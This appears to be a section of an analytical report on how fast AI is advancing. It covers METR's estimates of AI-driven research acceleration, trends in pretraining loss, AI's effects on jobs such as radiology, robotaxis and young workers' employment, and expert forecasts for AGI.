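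A 2025 trial by METR supports this suspicion. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are long out of date, and today's probably do save time, but people's impressions of how much may be no more accurate.

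Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain in research depends on how well extra code can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and code has a weight of one-third in research, eight times as much code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. The gain is smaller if most of the extra code serves experiments that would not have been worth a person's time.

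### How fast the models are improving

A more direct approach is to assess the resulting models instead of the work that produces them. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024, a figure quoted in the Russian report on OpenAI's agents. A difference of a few points between one release and the next means little because individual scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

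A new training method can also speed up progress without much help from AI in the research, at least on the kinds of task it suits. The rate of growth on the index almost doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The exception was a coding test that developers had not focused on in training, and which allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

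The strongest evidence of faster research comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR had access to internal data on training and compute, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

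METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of this figure. If the causes simply add up, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. By Amdahl's law, Anthropic would get the same speed-up if AI made roughly 40% of its research work instant. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a larger supply of chips for experiments could still have contributed.

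Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

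The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The increase therefore doesn't mean that research sped up further in between. He concedes that with only the public models, the same data could show a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

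OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. On its own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch's long-run rate of 14. The claim that progress has doubled therefore depends mainly on one company's figures.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI bases its case for a sharp change on a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that GPT-4 typically gave the right token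 a probability of 40%. A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed instead. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value, a gap of 0.50 shrinks by 0.05 the first time and by 0.045 the second. Steady growth in compute therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

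Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only "in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the fall similarly but in more detail. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model in about March 2026 that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company could then use the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

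The long pause also makes the ratio look more dramatic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, it fell by an average of nearly 0.06 a year, and the 2026 rate is less than three times that. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI used only a small sample of code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

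Better training data may be another cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The study ends before the 2026 break, and AI can help improve data too, but the results show that pretraining can advance a long way without cleverer algorithms.

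Loss also doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing drawbacks of the measure. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, clearly shows this limitation.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
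|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss therefore does not show that the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold.

### A jump or a loop

A backlog of research can produce one burst of progress before the old pace returns, whereas AI that helps to build better AI can keep raising the pace. The two patterns are hard to tell apart early on. The table illustrates this with a simple example, giving the points gained on a capabilities index under three assumptions.

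| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10 points, then 14 a year | 17 | 24 | 38 | 52 |
| Steady 28 a year | 14 | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| 14 a year at first, with the pace doubling every year | 8 | 20 | 61 | 141 |

After six months, the pace that keeps doubling has produced the smallest gain. After a year, the three totals are still within eight points of one another, about the width of the range for Gemini 3 Pro's score. METR's data since the change cover one year for Anthropic and nine months for OpenAI. A fit of two straight lines also cannot show that progress is still speeding up, because it assumes a constant pace after the break.

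Even a lasting doubling of the pace of progress need not lead to an explosion. Suppose each point of progress makes AI enough better at research to add half a point more, which adds another quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, so progress settles at twice its former pace. In this model, tripling the pace would require each point to add two-thirds of a point, and the loop would sustain itself only if each point added a full point. METR's estimates of 1.3 to 3 times all imply less feedback than that, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the feedback may be growing, since agents improved a great deal between March and October.

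Companies could separate the causes by measuring how quickly their methods improve when compute for both training and experiments is held fixed. If the rate of improvement keeps rising over several generations of models, neither extra chips nor a backlog can explain it for long. Companies could also give randomly chosen teams last year's agents, though by the staff's own valuation this would be like taking away 40% of their colleagues.

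Where the main ideas come from may give an earlier signal. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, one of them said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had identified key insights. Another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

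## What has been observed in labour markets

AI laboratories give their agents new work almost as soon as the agents can do it. Most other employers are slower, and some still compete to hire people for work that machines did well in tests years ago.

### Radiologists, ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans (Assodigitale, *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro*, 2026). CheXNet, a neural network released a year later, was fast and free, and it detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 US regulators had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology (Eadicicco, *This job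 has become the ultimate case study*, 2026).

Demand for radiologists has nevertheless reached a record. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), which summarises Mousa's figures, reports that American hospitals offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000. Official forecasters expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

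One explanation is that reading scans takes up only 36% of a radiologist's time. Radiologists spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration. If AI read every scan instantly and without error, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100, but a hospital would still need all 100 if the number of patients grew by 56%. AI can add to demand by producing good MRI images from fewer measurements, so that each scanner can serve more patients. Other staff then become the bottleneck. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, according to a commentary by Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

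The systems also perform worse in practice than in tests. Slashdot reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. A doctor can be useful even alongside a more accurate system. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford imagines a system that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans, while radiologists find 90%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 0.5% of the nodules.

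The remaining explanation is law and liability. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now, and other hospital leaders say regulations prevent it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece in the trade press, replies that AI isn't ready and that replacement would shift the risk to patients. Employment figures can't settle this dispute, because hospitals would keep their radiologists whichever side is right.

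Radiology shows that a machine can beat professionals at a central part of their job for nearly a decade without reducing demand for them. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since most radiology AI systems are specialised and none can do the other 64% of the work. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez had the same reservation, saying most jobs are reasonably safe unless AI becomes "sort of AGI".

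### Driverless taxis

Robotaxis do take over the main task of a job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless cars in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that they provide more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

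Extending robotaxi service to freeways has been much harder than offering it on city streets. Google had freeways in mind when it started the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

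Events over the next twelve months confirmed his view. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

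Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in crash statistics. The cars can therefore have an excellent safety record and still alarm a regulator responsible for road workers. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists other unusual situations that the cars have handled badly, including stopped school buses, flooded streets and a power cut. Any one driver rarely meets these situations, but a large fleet meets them all the time. Because the cars share software, a flaw in one is probably present in all of them, which gives a regulator reason to stop the whole fleet at once. A successful repair can also reach every car at once.

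Losing the freeways is expensive for Waymo mainly because of airport trips, which Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, calls "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). City rides continue. This fits the slow, uneven diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it is also real automation, because Waymo provides half a million rides a week without paying drivers.

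### Call centres, freelance writing and programming

Displacement is easier to see in work that consists of exchanging text or speech with customers. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a September 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis that found employment in US call centres 39% below its earlier trend. The figure compares employment with where the trend would have led, so call centres have not necessarily cut 39% of their staff, and companies may have moved some of the work abroad. Across occupations generally, the same analysis found that an extra 10% of exposure to AI was associated with annual employment growth only 0.1 percentage points lower.

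Generative AI affected freelancers early because their clients can stop hiring them at any time. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report cites another study in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

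By September 2025, the number of young software developers in a large set of American payrolls was about 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers was steady or rising. Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas* reports this and also that total employment of US programmers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared. After four years of this slower growth, there would be about 11% fewer programmers than if the earlier trend had continued, even if nobody had lost a job.

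The same article suggests that these occupations have fared worse than radiology because their tasks are easier to separate. A company can route simple customer queries to a machine and leave the rest to a smaller staff. Tasks are harder to separate when they depend on a relationship with the client or on a responsibility that nobody can hand over, such as a doctor's responsibility for a diagnosis.

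### The gap for young workers

The programmers' figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched research on AI and jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

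Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

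This gap has opened mostly because employers have hired fewer young people; they have not dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. There has been little effect on base pay. Figures from the job site Indeed, reported in Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026), show that advertised pay has risen faster in exposed jobs than in others since ChatGPT's release, though least at entry level.

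Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after various adjustments.

| Adjusted for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
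| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

With all three adjustments, the difference is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for education accounts for most of the reduction. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs in general, or AI may mainly hurt graduate jobs, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The team found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation. But the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

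The other main objection is timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, calculated how likely workers in each occupation were to claim unemployment insurance. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after the release. The risk closely followed interest rates. Once the team controlled for interest rates, the period since ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

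These results conflict less than they seem to. Graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a hiring freeze could leave Frank's measure unchanged. His team also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, a decline that also began before ChatGPT. This is harder to reconcile with AI as the original cause. However, those career histories stop at the end of 2024, and Brynjolfsson's gap has widened since then, long after interest rates peaked. Something else probably started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

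In the summer of 2026, a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was in much wider use. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

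Unemployment figures don't include graduates who settle for worse jobs, though, such as a programmer who ends up working in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into sectors that pay less.

Other reviewers are more sceptical. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls it premature to say that AI has harmed particular groups. The evidence of harm to young workers is strong enough to take seriously, but it is unknown how much of that harm AI caused.

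### The American economy in late 2026

In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025. Unemployment fell despite the job losses because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that, with more people retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, economists think the country needs only 0 to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep pace with its population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. Slow hiring by itself is therefore weak evidence of automation. The largest cuts came in hotels, restaurants and bars, where AI does little of the work.

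Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers laid off 1.6 million people in October alone, according to the official count reported in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026).

The count can also be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it misses companies that leave posts empty without announcing it. A similar tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Much of this movement must reflect a few large announcements and what employers choose to say, since AI's abilities did not drop and recover in those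 six months.

Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure covers a different period and counts announcements. The construction jobs also come from building AI's infrastructure rather than using AI, and they could disappear if investment slowed.

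Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and adds 9,000 by making others more productive, a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The economy has added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, so by this estimate AI noticeably slows job growth but is far from the main influence on it.

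Employers report even less of an effect from AI. In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among those that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Among those that don't, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI users that cut staff said AI had played an important part, which comes to about 1% of all AI users. Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

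All these figures come from an economy in which about a quarter of US business establishments use AI at all, and the best systems still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. They show that jobs don't vanish as soon as machines do well on tests, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of AI that could do whole jobs better and more cheaply. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so that model would also predict a healthy labour market today.

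A recession could change employers' behaviour sooner than any new AI model would. Earlier waves of automation tended to displace more workers when the economy was weak, according to a Goldman analysis in IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Companies that now save money by not hiring juniors might then start to dismiss experienced staff, who have so far kept their jobs.

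## What experts and the public expect, and how past forecasts fared

Labour statistics describe the AI that employers already use, but only forecasts exist for AI that could do whole jobs better and more cheaply than people. The research group AI Impacts has been collecting these forecasts from AI researchers since 2016.

### Two questions, seventy years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. The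 combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

Both definitions require much more than AGI, which need not be better or cheaper than people. They are also nearly equivalent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents asked about occupations to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service.

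The gap has appeared in every round. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers in 2016 put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on those results, gives dates of 2042 and 2098.

| Year of survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation by | Gap |
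|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The order of the questions is one likely cause. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a very hard case in mind. Suppose a researcher expects machines to master the typical job by 2045 and the hardest one by 2110. The researcher should answer both questions with a date around 2110, but only the question about occupations follows a reminder to think about the hardest job.

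An older survey fits this explanation. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. The last tasks to be automated are also important in economists' weak-link models.

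Dates such as 2116 also depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's pairs and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. If a researcher's last answer is a 30% chance within fifty years, she hasn't said when the chance will reach 50%, so that date depends on the formula used for the curve.

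### Expectations of an explosion

AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback might make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023 more than half of the respondents thought there was at least an "about even" chance that this argument was broadly correct. The argument starts from the point where AI does this work, which is later than AGI.

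Researchers gave much lower odds that machines would far surpass people soon after reaching human level. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an earlier poll, also gives a median of 10% for superintelligence within two years, but 75% within thirty. In that poll, HLMI only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI, and respondents expected it around 2040 to 2050. So most of them expected superintelligence to follow AGI eventually, but not at once. Both polls predate today's language models.

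In a small, more recent survey from October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 5.9% thought superintelligence did, and 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. So at least about 17 researchers thought AGI had arrived without superintelligence, and at least about 21 thought AI could already improve itself but had not yet produced superintelligence. They may still expect it to come.

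### What is supposed to happen in 2028

In headlines, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both predict AGI in about 2028, but they mean different things by the term.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On his scale, full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said it was premature to claim that anyone had built AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally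 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He expected full AGI to take another three to six years, or until 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

Hassabis reserves the term AGI for something like Legg's full version. At Davos in January 2026, he said it must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and physical skill as well (remarks reproduced in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He has since proposed an "Einstein Test" (mentioned in Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*), which would show whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's models could make a similar leap.

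Hassabis has shortened his forecast quickly. At Davos he said five to ten years, in May he said 2030, give or take a year, and he has since said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. He therefore now expects the harder milestone a few years earlier than it would fall on Legg's scale. Gary Marcus shares Hassabis's definition but says AGI won't come this decade.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts what AI will do inside AI companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines the "Automated Coder" milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The next milestones are AI that can replace the best human AI researchers and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

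The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was the acceleration that METR had found at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

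These forecasts have moved in both directions. The April 2025 scenario treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. By the end of 2025 progress looked slower, and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", while the project's model predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In early 2026 he moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this much within a year are sensitive to new evidence, and METR's estimate is uncertain.

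None of these milestones implies that AI will be doing people's jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a separate date for that. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and calls the time from AGI until AI actually does half of them the "diffusion gap".

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 (September 2026); provisionally 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
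| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI doing half of those jobs | 50% within ten years of being able to |
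| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

Anyone who quotes "the date for AGI" from such a list can choose almost any year from 2027 to the end of the century.

Panels of economists and forecasters expect AI to have large effects, but ones well short of ending work. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. In the survey's fastest scenarios, AI drives US growth to rates not seen since the Second World War, and a smaller share of people work or look for work.

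### Jobs people would refuse to hand over

The AI Impacts definition leaves out whether customers and voters would accept automation, so even in 2098 people might still hold jobs that machines could do better. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations given what AI could do at the time. This rose to 58% when the survey described an AI that did the work better than people and at lower cost.

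Respondents found it morally repugnant to replace people in 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, however well the AI performed. Some resistance to AI workers is therefore a matter of principle, but most is about quality and could fade as AI improves.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that machines will inevitably do all human work. Twelve per cent of occupations can be much more or much less than 12% of jobs, since some occupations employ far more people than others. There are far more carers than priests, for example. People also don't always act on the views they give in surveys. Someone who objects to AI therapists may feel differently when they need help at night and the waiting list for a human therapist is two months long.

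### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Forecasts depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most-cited authors in AI. People who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2018 that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences.

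AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has published at certain venues, but most don't reply (15% did in 2023). A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers with little interest in the risks of AI had ignored the invitation. The survey team compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of those who replied with those of the researchers who didn't.

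In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. These staff see unreleased models, so having too few of them may have made the combined forecast dates later.

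Wording can mislead readers even when the respondents understood the question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and skilled forecasters every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario for AI was the closest match to reality. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be nearly certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it has. The institute corrected its description of the figure after readers objected.

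Company leaders have the best information, but they also have the most to gain from short timelines, which attract investors and staff and can make a company look indispensable to governments. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe his dates too. Motives like these are a reason to check a person's earlier forecasts, and there are now enough forecasts to do that.

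### The record since early 2025

The most thorough check of past forecasts is by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and takes part in the institute's panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

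| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
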